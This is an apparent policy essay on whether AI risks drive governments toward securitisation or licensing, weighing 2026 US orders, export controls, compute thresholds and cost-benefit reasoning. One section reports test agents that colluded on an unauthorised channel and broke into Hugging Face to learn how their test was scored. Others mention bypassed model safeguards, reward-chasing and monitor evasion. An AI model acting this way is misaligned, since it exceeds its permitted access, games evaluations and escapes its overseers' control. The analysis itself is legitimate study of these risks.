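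Precedents rarely settle whether a government will take control of a technology, because governments have treated militarily important technologies very differently. The US government built the first nuclear weapons itself and for years allowed no private ownership of nuclear fuel. It treated strong encryption as a munition until 1996, then moved commercial products to lighter controls and relaxed most of those in 2000. The internet began with military funding, but private companies now run most of it. A writer who cites only the Manhattan Project has chosen a precedent because it ended in government control, and has left out the cases that ended differently.

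### How often disasters change policy

For decades, political scientists have studied how danger leads to government action, mostly by looking at natural disasters and industrial accidents. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described three streams that usually run separately: problems that worry people, proposals developed by specialists, and politics, including elections and the public mood. A major change becomes likely when the three come together, in what he called a policy window. A disaster mainly affects the problem stream. If nobody has a workable proposal, or the people in power dislike the available ones, the window can close before the government acts. According to a summary by Mowl, Kingdon also found that crises mattered more in transport policy than in health policy.

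A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most such events change which issues dominate discussion in their field. Interest groups often then try to widen or contain the discussion. But a government can discuss a problem at length and do nothing. Galanis et al. (2026), who model how climate disasters affect beliefs and policy, call this the "attention–policy translation failure".

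*Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?* (Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold, 2024) examines whether major floods led to changes in Swiss flood policy between 1848 and 2020. It identifies 13 major floods and three fundamental policy changes, and uses process tracing to see which floods contributed to a change. Only the floods of 1868, 1987 and 2005 did. The main laws came nine years after the 1868 flood and four years after the 1987 flood. Only the 2005 flood attracted much newspaper coverage or activity in parliament, so neither distinguished these three floods from the rest.

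Glaus and her colleagues conclude that a flood changes policy only if it is severe and some people already want the change. Severity may matter more than this suggests, because in their own data the three floods that changed policy were also the three that did the most economic damage. If damage made no difference, the chance of that match would be one in 286. However, the match may partly reflect how researchers assign causes, since they may more readily credit a new law to a well-known flood than to a less known one.

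Two of the failures are useful for thinking about AI. The 1876 flood affected half the Swiss cantons, but politicians reacted cautiously because reforms already under way met the demand for action. New bodies and guidelines appeared around the time of the floods of 1993, 1999 and 2000 and seemed to respond to them, but the government had already decided on the main change, giving rivers more space.

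A much broader study of 85 countries, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), found no general effect of disasters on policy. It compared the number and severity of each country's disasters in 2007–2011 with the country's own long-term average, then looked at whether its policies for reducing disaster risk improved in 2011–2015. Countries with unusually bad disasters improved no more than the others, and on some measures slightly less. About three quarters of all the countries reported some improvement, so finding better policies in a country after a disaster is very weak evidence that the disaster caused them.

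The countries graded themselves on a five-point scale covering 22 activities in an international plan, so the study could easily miss a single important law. For example, Japan's score did not change after the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident, even though Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012. The study is good evidence against the general rule that worse disasters produce better policy, but weaker evidence about whether a particular disaster could produce a particular law.

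Neither study gives a percentage that applies directly to AI. The figure of three out of 13 comes from a small sample in one country, and a fundamental change in policy is a demanding standard. But a writer who puts the chance of licensing after a serious cyberattack at 90% should be able to explain why this case is so different from floods. A good explanation would name the officials who already want licences, the proposal they have ready and the law that lets them adopt it.

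### Leicht's case against certainty

To forecast securitisation is to predict that national security bodies will take over decisions about AI from companies and civilian officials, which is a stronger claim than that governments will pass a law. In March 2025, Leicht complained in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that influential writers took this for granted. His examples were *Situational Awareness*, which forecasts a state-run project, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes that great powers deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

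Leicht treats securitisation as a matter of degree. The Manhattan Project is at one end of his scale, energy production is in the middle, and computers and the internet are near the other end. He thought that in early 2025 the United States had barely securitised AI. Defence contracts for AI were a tiny part of the military budget, and when President Trump presented Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits. China's government supported its AI companies much as it supported its car makers.

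Leicht admitted that defence policy can move slowly and then very fast, so he also gave reasons to expect delay:

- Private investors were already paying for AI development because the products sell. Nuclear weapons had no such market, so progress on them depended on government money.
- The United States was ahead of China under the existing arrangement, which made a costly change hard to justify.
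- The part of Trump's coalition that cared most about AI wanted the government to leave technology companies alone.
- Current models seemed to him more useful to businesses than to armed forces, which need greater reliability.

He thought these barriers might not hold, and wrote that national security interests could outweigh them, especially after an external shock. He claimed only that securitisation was not certain. This is easy to defend because no later event could refute it by itself. Even if securitisation happened, that would not show it had been certain. The essay's list of barriers is more useful, because a reader can check whether each one held.

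Leicht also pointed out that many of the people making the forecast stood to gain if it came true. Established AI companies could use government contracts and security rules to keep out new competitors. Defence contractors could win business. Safety advocates could hope that a Republican government would regulate a strategic weapon more readily than a commercial product. These motives are a reason to ask for evidence beyond the forecasters' confidence, though they don't show that the forecast is wrong.

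### When a forecast changes its own chances

Leicht's main worry was that the forecast could help cause securitisation. If companies and policy organisations say that national security bodies will soon be in charge, others will prepare by rewriting their proposals in the language of security and seeking allies in the defence ministry. Officials will then hear mostly about security and have security proposals ready to use. In Kingdon's terms, the forecast would fill the policy stream with security proposals before any policy window opens.

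Predictions of securitisation can make it more likely, which makes the link between a security threat and government action hard to test. Suppose the chance of securitisation within three years is 30% if nobody influential predicts it and 50% if many influential people do. If those people forecast 50%, they are right, but the figure includes the effect of their forecast. A reader may wrongly take it as a measure of how strongly the technology itself pushes governments to act.

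Seeing the forecast come true doesn't solve the problem. If forecasts never prevent securitisation, the share of successes that would not have happened without them is

(0.5 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 40%

Calculating this requires the 30%, the chance if nobody had made the forecast. Nobody can observe that case, and the success would look the same whether the true figure were 10% or 49%.

A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. Leicht wanted to rouse a coalition of free-market advocates, opponents of an arms race and safety researchers. If a prediction of state control had alarmed such a coalition into preventing that control, the prediction would have been wrong even if the pressure on the government was real.

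Researchers could partly test Leicht's mechanism. They could collect private forecasts that stay sealed until the date has passed, since these can't influence officials. They could compare governments where public forecasts circulated widely with governments where few people had read them. They could also check internal documents for what prompted officials to act. A memo that cited the forecasts as proof that the change was coming anyway would support the mechanism. A memo about a newly discovered technical danger would count against it, though the forecasts could still have shaped how the official understood the danger.

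### What the US government did in June 2026

In early 2026, US policy still relied on private companies. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a March debate in which students noted that much of the strategy consisted of recommendations, and that Congress had not yet provided the legal authority and money to enforce it.

In May the White House considered reviewing new AI models before release, apparently in response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that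 the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allowed up to 30.

On 2 June, Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early access. The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing.

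Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

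On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI confirmed that it was initially limiting its GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted organisations. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), and said this should not become the long-term default. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day.

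These events are hard to reconcile with the idea that governments act once the damage is obvious. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* explains that the June order to Anthropic followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The government did not publicly identify a specific threat, and Anthropic said that other available models could do the same things. Officials therefore acted on a demonstration of what might happen. In the sample argument, this is another route to link 4's conclusion, leading from capability to government action without the rise in damage.

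Another possible explanation is that officials were hostile to Anthropic in particular. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) mentions speculation along these lines, since the Department of War had already designated the company a supply-chain risk. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that hostility was not the only reason, but it could still explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request. A senior official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate, which would also explain the difference. If the reason was specific to one company, the episode is weaker evidence of what governments will do when the next dangerous model appears.

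### Powers that looked insufficient

On 8 June, an article in Just Security predicted that courts would immediately block any permit system for AI models that lacked a plausible legal basis. Four days later, the Commerce Department found a basis that few people had considered.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the Commerce Department's legal argument. The department relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Both uses were new. The department had never before treated an AI model as a controlled item separate from its source code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress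 would give it power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. But the department ended the controls after only 19 days. A legally weak measure can still achieve its purpose if a company complies before a judge can rule. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks the companies probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

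Someone assessing link 4 should therefore consider which existing powers officials might stretch, as well as which new laws they might pass. Government can also act faster when fewer people must agree. A senior Commerce official testified that other agencies did not review the order to Anthropic, because no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

### What the Hugging Face incident could have caused

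In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

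It has the marks of a focusing event, and several government actions followed it. But the dates contradict much of the account a writer could easily give, in which the whole of 2026 proves that warning shots make governments act.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Could the July break-in have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on a voluntary framework | No, the order came first |
| 12 June | Export controls on two Anthropic models | No, the controls came first |
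| 26 June | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | No, the release came first |
| Early August | Unpublished framework for early access | It may have affected the content, but the June order had already set the deadline |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Possibly |
| 16 November | California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Yes, the lawsuit is about the break-in |
| 3 December | Deadlines for safety teams and outside auditors | Possibly, but only as part of the accord |

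The lawsuit is the clearest case of the attack leading to government action. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state could not have made this claim without the attack. But a state suing one company is very different from national security bodies taking control of AI.

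The voluntary accord is harder to judge. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord's content fits the break-in fairly well, because safety teams and auditors deal with what happens inside a company, whereas the June measures were about who could use a model.

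This is only weak evidence. People had proposed outside audits before the accord, and in early August De Mooy described a bill in Congress that included them. The government had also intervened three times in the month before July, so another intervention within three months would have been likely even without an incident. The accord and the December deadlines should count as one response, since the deadlines put the accord into practice.

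The best evidence would be the history of the accord's drafts. If officials had already written the commitments on auditors in June, the break-in can't have led to them, although it may have persuaded companies to sign. If the commitments first appeared in August, with notes referring to Hugging Face, that would be nearly conclusive evidence that the break-in led to them.

### Comparing the response with the forecast

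On Leicht's scale, the United States moved some way towards securitisation in 2026. The director of the National Security Agency now decides which models the framework covers, and the Commerce Department used national security powers to control who could use a commercial product. People who predicted that security officials would become more involved were right.

The state-run project is a separate prediction, and the events of 2026 support it much less. Companies still build the models. The accord calls for them to hire auditors and set up their own safety teams, which would make little sense if the government planned to run the work itself. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the policy in June as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Aschenbrenner forecast a government project by 2027 or 2028, so the prediction has not failed yet.

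Control over releases could make a state project more likely, since officials who review models learn more about them and may want more say. It could also make one less likely, because a government that can delay a dangerous model by sending a letter has less reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars building its own. A writer who cites the June controls in support of the forecast needs a reason to expect the first effect to be larger.

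The record on Leicht's barriers is mixed. Opposition from the technology industry apparently delayed the June order and helped to weaken it, but did not prevent the export controls 10 days after the signing. Private money still pays for development, as he expected. The evidence partly supports his warning that securitisation is irreversible. The department lifted its controls within three weeks, but according to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic agreed in return to coordinate with the government on future models and to restrict Mythos 5 to approved US organisations.

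### Slippery slopes as chains of decisions

A slippery-slope argument opposes a first step by claiming that it will lead to a much worse one. Like any other causal chain, the argument is as strong as the evidence for its links, although many textbooks list it as a fallacy. Most of these links are decisions by governments.

On 7 May 2026, before Trump signed the order, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) made an argument of this kind against government review of AI models. China required internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended registration to public AI services in 2023. Officials then began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics, so registration became licensing. Loesel feared that an American review would develop in the same way. He recommended voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,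 a Commerce Department body that already examined models before release.

Other critics also saw the voluntary approach as part of a slippery slope. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written in late June, said the executive order had in practice created compulsory approval and that events had confirmed this. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) later used similar terms.

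In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh asks how one decision could make a later one more likely, even among people who oppose the later one. His definition requires the first decision to materially increase the probability of the second, not merely precede it. The table applies several of his mechanisms to the claim that voluntary testing leads to licensing.

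| Mechanism | How it could work here | Evidence that it is working |
|---|---|---|
| The first step lowers the cost of the next | The government builds tests and hires staff, so compulsory testing needs little extra spending | Officials propose licences that use the same tests |
| The first step changes attitudes | People come to see review before release as normal | Former opponents accept review after seeing it in use |
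| The first step creates a need for enforcement | One company refuses to take part, and officials ask for power to compel it | Officials cite the refusal when they ask for the power |
| The first step changes who has political power | Companies that already submit to testing want their rivals to bear the same cost | Those companies lobby for a compulsory rule |

The voluntary framework could also make licensing less likely. If it works well enough, legislators may see no need for a law, as Swiss politicians saw no need for one after the flood of 1876. A writer who describes only the ways the framework could lead to licensing has therefore not shown that it makes licensing more likely overall.

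Walton, in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* (2015), distinguishes slippery-slope arguments from other warnings about bad consequences by adding the condition that decision-makers lose control somewhere along the sequence. The sequence must include a grey area with no obvious stopping place, and something such as precedent or public acceptance must drive the decision-makers through it. Walton thinks a slippery-slope argument can be reasonable if the writer fills in the steps between the first and the last, and each step survives critical questions.

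Loesel's Chinese example shows a sequence of steps, but it is weak evidence of lost control. China's government may have wanted political control of AI from the beginning and introduced it in stages, which would make the sequence a deliberate plan rather than a slippery slope. American officials also showed that they could still turn back when they lifted the export controls in June. Companies, however, may find it hard to be the first to refuse once the government expects to see every new model.

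Psychological experiments support one of the possible drivers. In *The Psychological Mechanism of the Slippery Slope Argument* (2011), Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford proposed that a decision about one case shifts the boundary of the category people put it in. They found that people considered a slippery-slope argument stronger when its first and last cases were more alike. People who learned that one case belonged to a category were also more willing to include a similar one. If officials decide that a model that writes working attacks is dangerous enough to review, they may soon see a slightly weaker model the same way.

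These were judgements by individuals about short descriptions, and a government may behave differently, especially if it has to follow a published rule. De Mooy notes that older export controls used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key. Everyone can see when officials change a public threshold, but the test for AI models is classified, so officials could change it without outsiders noticing.

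### Did voluntary testing lead to licensing?

In this debate, "licensing" can refer to at least three things. Section 3(c) of the order concerns a legal duty to obtain permission before releasing a model. Critics use "de facto licensing" to mean that companies don't feel free to release a model until officials are satisfied. The licence that the Commerce Department demanded from Anthropic was an export licence for two named models. Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for the others.

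The June shutdown is poor evidence that the voluntary framework caused any kind of licensing. The framework did not exist yet, since officials had until August to design it. The department used a 2018 law to respond to a report from another company, and it could have done the same if Trump had never signed the order.

The release of GPT-5.6 fits the claim better. OpenAI showed the government what the models could do, the government asked for a limited release, and OpenAI agreed while the two sides worked out a regular process. Without the preview, officials would have known less about what to ask for. But OpenAI had also just seen a competitor lose its newest products overnight because of export controls. If that was why it agreed, the pressure came from those controls, and a country with no voluntary testing could have gotten the same limited release.

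Seeing what happens to a developer that declines to take part would help separate these explanations. If it releases a powerful model without government access and faces no consequences, the framework is voluntary in practice. If officials respond with another export order, the system is compulsory, though that would not show that the voluntary step made it compulsory. Even then, outsiders may not be able to tell, because the framework is secret and a company that gives in privately leaves no public refusal to examine.

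## From a credible danger to a justified policy

Suppose the first four links of the sample argument are right: models improve, criminals use them, the damage rises and governments are ready to act. It still doesn't follow that governments should require licences. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. In policy writing the move is often "the danger is serious, so we must do X", which needs at least three more premises:

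1. X would reduce the danger here, given the companies, criminals and officials that this country has.
2. X would do better than the alternatives, including waiting.
3. The costs and side effects of X are acceptable.

Evidence that the danger is real does not support any of the three. The first two are mostly matters of fact, while the third also depends on what people value.

### A simple cost-benefit test

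A rough way to combine these premises is to act if

p × L × r > C

where p is the chance of the danger if nobody takes the measure, L is the loss if it happens, r is the share of that loss the measure would avert, and C is the cost of the measure.

Suppose p is 5%, L is £100 billion and C is £0.8 billion. The expected loss is £5 billion. If the measure averts a fifth of that loss (r = 0.2), the benefit is £1 billion and the measure passes. If it averts a tenth (r = 0.1), the benefit is £0.5 billion and it fails. The measure breaks even at r = 0.16, and a writer could spend a whole paper defending the 5% without giving any reason to think that r is above or below 0.16.

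The value of p should be the risk without the policy. Most forecasts of AI risk allow for what people will do about it, so they already include some of the benefit of the measures under discussion. Suppose the risk is 10% without licences, licences would halve it, and a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will require them. The forecast will be 6%. Someone who uses 6% as p will calculate that licences reduce the risk by 3 percentage points instead of 5. A reader made a similar point in reply to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, and added that AI has no clear "no action" baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable simply to sell them.

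Passing the test also doesn't make a measure the best choice. If paying hospitals to repair their software would avert a quarter of the expected loss at a cost of 0.5, the net benefit would be 0.75, compared with 0.2 for licences at r = 0.2. The repairs would leave an expected loss of 3.75. Licences that avert a fifth of that would be worth 0.75, which is less than their cost of 0.8, so they would no longer pass the test.

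Published recommendations sometimes compare alternatives. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team sets out four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, lists the advantages and drawbacks of each, and rates each one's risk of four kinds of catastrophe. The team prefers building an international ability to halt AI development and then halting it. It rates this option as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium risk for locking in bad values or a bad regime. It rates a project run by the US government as high risk for everything except misuse.

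The comparison makes the team's reasoning easy to challenge. But the team rates each scenario as if it were already in place, and lists "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the one it favours. A government choosing which scenario to pursue also needs to know how likely the attempt is to succeed and what happens if it fails halfway.

### Why a policy that worked elsewhere may not work here

The usual evidence for r is that a similar policy worked somewhere else. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the policy analyst Jeremy Hardie explain that a policy needs supporting factors to produce a result, and these may have been present where it worked but absent in the new setting.

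One of their examples is class size. In the 1980s, researchers in Tennessee randomly assigned pupils to small or ordinary classes, and those in small classes learned more. In 1996, California cut class sizes across the state. It quickly hired thousands of teachers, many of them not fully qualified, and schools turned rooms meant for other activities into classrooms. Evaluators found no clear gains that they could attribute to the smaller classes. The Tennessee result was sound, but it came from schools that had enough space and teachers for smaller classes.

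Cartwright and Hardie's account therefore requires a writer to defend three claims: that the policy caused the result where it was tried, that it can play the same causal role where it is now proposed, and that the supporting factors are present in the new setting or that someone will supply them. A randomised trial is excellent evidence for the first claim but may be no evidence for the third.

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons often fail at this point. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear non-proliferation was enforceable, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent for AI, because the main techniques are well known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best.

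Computing power is probably the nearest equivalent to uranium, since training a leading model takes large numbers of advanced chips. Kapoor and Narayanan accept export controls on chips as a modest measure but think the controls can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. They also warn that a single breakthrough in cheaper training could undo a policy that depends on scarcity.

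### The example of training-compute thresholds

Several governments have used training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model, to decide which AI models a rule covers. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which Lawfare described at the time as more than any existing model had used. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, signed that September, uses the same number to define a "frontier model", and so does New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025. Both laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10²⁵, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

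Regulators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But a threshold reduces a danger only if the dangerous models are above it, officials can identify those models, and the resulting duties are effective.

The first of these factors looks weaker than it did. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates had typically been too high. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, adds that many were far below that number.

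Better methods get more out of each operation. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, one twenty-seventh as many. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations would then miss more and more models of the same ability.

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the two statements are compatible. At any given time, a company with more chips can run more experiments and serve more users, even if no single training run exceeds the threshold. Compute may therefore remain a good guide to which companies to watch, even if it becomes a poor way to identify dangerous models.

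California's definition counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) as well as the original run, so a figure for the original run alone cannot show that a model falls outside the law. And a company that has trained even one model above the threshold can still have duties under SB 53.

Replacing compute with another single number brings similar problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thought this was much better than compute alone because so much recent progress had come from efficiency. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of ability.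 According to figures reported by IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902. But o3 scored higher on a general capability index, 149 against 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan warns that such a limit might also lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals that nobody intended. In the test's terms, this would lower r and might even make it negative. He would instead combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside the company, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next one.

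### What the test leaves out

The formula treats the decision as one that a government takes once. In reality it can often wait, learn something and then decide. Take the figures above with r = 0.2, where acting now has a net benefit of 0.2. Suppose that a year's research would show for certain whether the danger was coming. In the 5% of cases where it was, the government would spend 0.8 to avert a loss of 20. In the other 95% it would spend nothing. Waiting is then worth

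0.05 × (20 − 0.8) = 0.96

which is nearly five times as much as acting now.

This advantage disappears if the research is uninformative or the answer comes too late. With perfect research, acting now is better only if the chance that delay makes the measure useless is above about 79%. Real research on AI risk will resolve far less uncertainty, so a much smaller chance of being too late could make acting now better. One of the five questions the Federation of American Scientists suggests asking about any AI proposal is whether the evidence is likely to arrive before the risks or benefits are locked in, and whether anyone can speed up its collection.

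The case for acting early is stronger when the harm would be irreversible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific consensus is no reason to postpone measures to prevent such harm. But the principle doesn't determine which measure to take, and measures can be hard to reverse too. A licensing agency, for example, can be hard to abolish once it has staff and powers and companies benefit from the way it keeps rivals out.

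A government can sometimes avoid the choice by starting with a policy it can stop. If half of the 0.8 falls in the first year and the government can cancel the rest once it learns there is no danger, acting now is worth 0.58 instead of 0.2. *Radical Optionality* makes a general case for keeping options open. It assumes a real possibility of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years, and deep uncertainty about what such AI would do. Someone who thinks the next ten years of AI are fairly predictable has less reason to keep options open.

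The test also adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a loss of 0.8 counts the same whether it falls on a few large companies or on thousands of researchers who use free models. Kapoor and Narayanan think a policy needs a stronger justification when it restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, tries to prevent harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, or bypasses the normal process of government. They would rather invest in resilience, such as by helping schools and hospitals find flaws in their software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

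They say that resilience puts no costs on AI companies, but they give no figures for what taxpayers, hospitals and DNA suppliers would have to pay instead. They also admit that the US government has been bad at this kind of work. A fair comparison would weigh the licensing law that Congress might actually pass against the repairs that hospitals might actually make.

Finally, p may be unknown. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and as many as four might, so the chance of a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. You could estimate it at 1/3 from the sides you have seen, but that single number leaves out the range. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief, which is the strength of the evidence in favour, and the 4/6 Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting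 the evidence against from 1, and defines ignorance as the difference between the two.

Lohn applies this to the forecasters who gave AI a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. They might have had solid evidence, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe and three quarters against. Or they might have had almost no evidence, with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, which can also come out as 25%. He suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence for the outcome is and how strong the evidence against it is.

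The answers show whether research could change the number, but they aren't enough for a government to decide what to do. It can at least calculate the break-even probability, C ÷ (L × r), which is 4% when r = 0.2. If every plausible value of p is above that, the government doesn't need a more precise estimate of p. If the plausible values run from 0.1% to 50%, the government can't decide from the formula alone and has to choose how much weight to give the worst case.

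### How much evidence a policy needs

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI should play no part in policy. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, with a reliable theory or with a good track record, and they argue that none of these is available:

- Past cases work for car insurance, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before.
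- Theory works for asteroids, because physics connects the many small impacts we have seen to the large ones we haven't. No comparable theory covers technology and government.
- A track record can't show who is good at judging very unlikely events. Imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability, and another who also knows them but never gives a figure below 1%. On a standard scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

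They also point to how much the estimates vary. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

Hickman (2024) wrote the reply *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* while working for the forecasting website Metaculus. Her main complaint is that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and Hickman asks by how much. She also reports that, while news articles contradicted one another, Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before Russia invaded. This is a good argument for numerical forecasts of wars in the near future, but it doesn't answer the objection about track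 records, because wars have precedents and the forecast was settled within weeks.

Another reader, Englander, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of justification falls only on people who want to limit others' freedom. This is a principle about government, and better forecasts would not settle whether it is right. Someone who thinks companies should have to show their products are safe can accept everything the essay says about probabilities and still start from the opposite default.

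Casper and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, demanding so much evidence that nobody acts. They describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research in order to delay regulation. To avoid this, they distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They argue that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce evidence.

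They list 15 such measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, and the United States and the United Kingdom had each fully adopted one.

They defend compute thresholds on the same grounds. If a registration rule covers too many models, some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Kaplan's disclosure points to the opposite error, a rule that covers too few. Such a rule is still better than none if officials know about the gap, but it could be worse than none if they assume that every model below the threshold is harmless. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would address the gap with little added burden under a registration rule, but with much more under a licensing rule.

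Casper and colleagues criticised a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and others for making vague proposals and for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to industry. Such ties are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't refute it. In July 2025, Bommasani and 19 colleagues, including Narayanan, published a more specific version in *Science* and disclosed their interests. They recommend incentives for testing models before release, more disclosure to the public, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also want governments to strengthen defences that would help even without AI, and to agree in advance which evidence would lead to which response. People can settle those responses even if they disagree about when a danger will appear.

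The two sides now recommend mostly the same policies. Kapoor and Narayanan also list transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers as common ground, and complained in May 2026 that they had not yet seen concrete federal action on these measures. The main remaining dispute is whether to restrict development or release before there is strong evidence of harm.

The information an evidence-seeking rule produces is useful only if it could change a decision. In the example about waiting, perfect knowledge raised the value of the decision from 0.2 to 0.96, so it was worth at most 0.76. A report that no official reads, or that would lead to the same policy whatever it contained, is worth nothing. A writer who proposes a reporting rule should therefore say which results would change what the government does.

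### Planning for assumptions to fail

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) contrasts two ways of preparing for danger. Under "predict-then-act", a government ranks threats by likelihood and impact and prepares for those at the top. The UK's national risk assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. Under "monitor-and-adapt", a government decides in advance who will do what if a warning sign appears, and relies on tests of AI models rather than forecasts to trigger the response.

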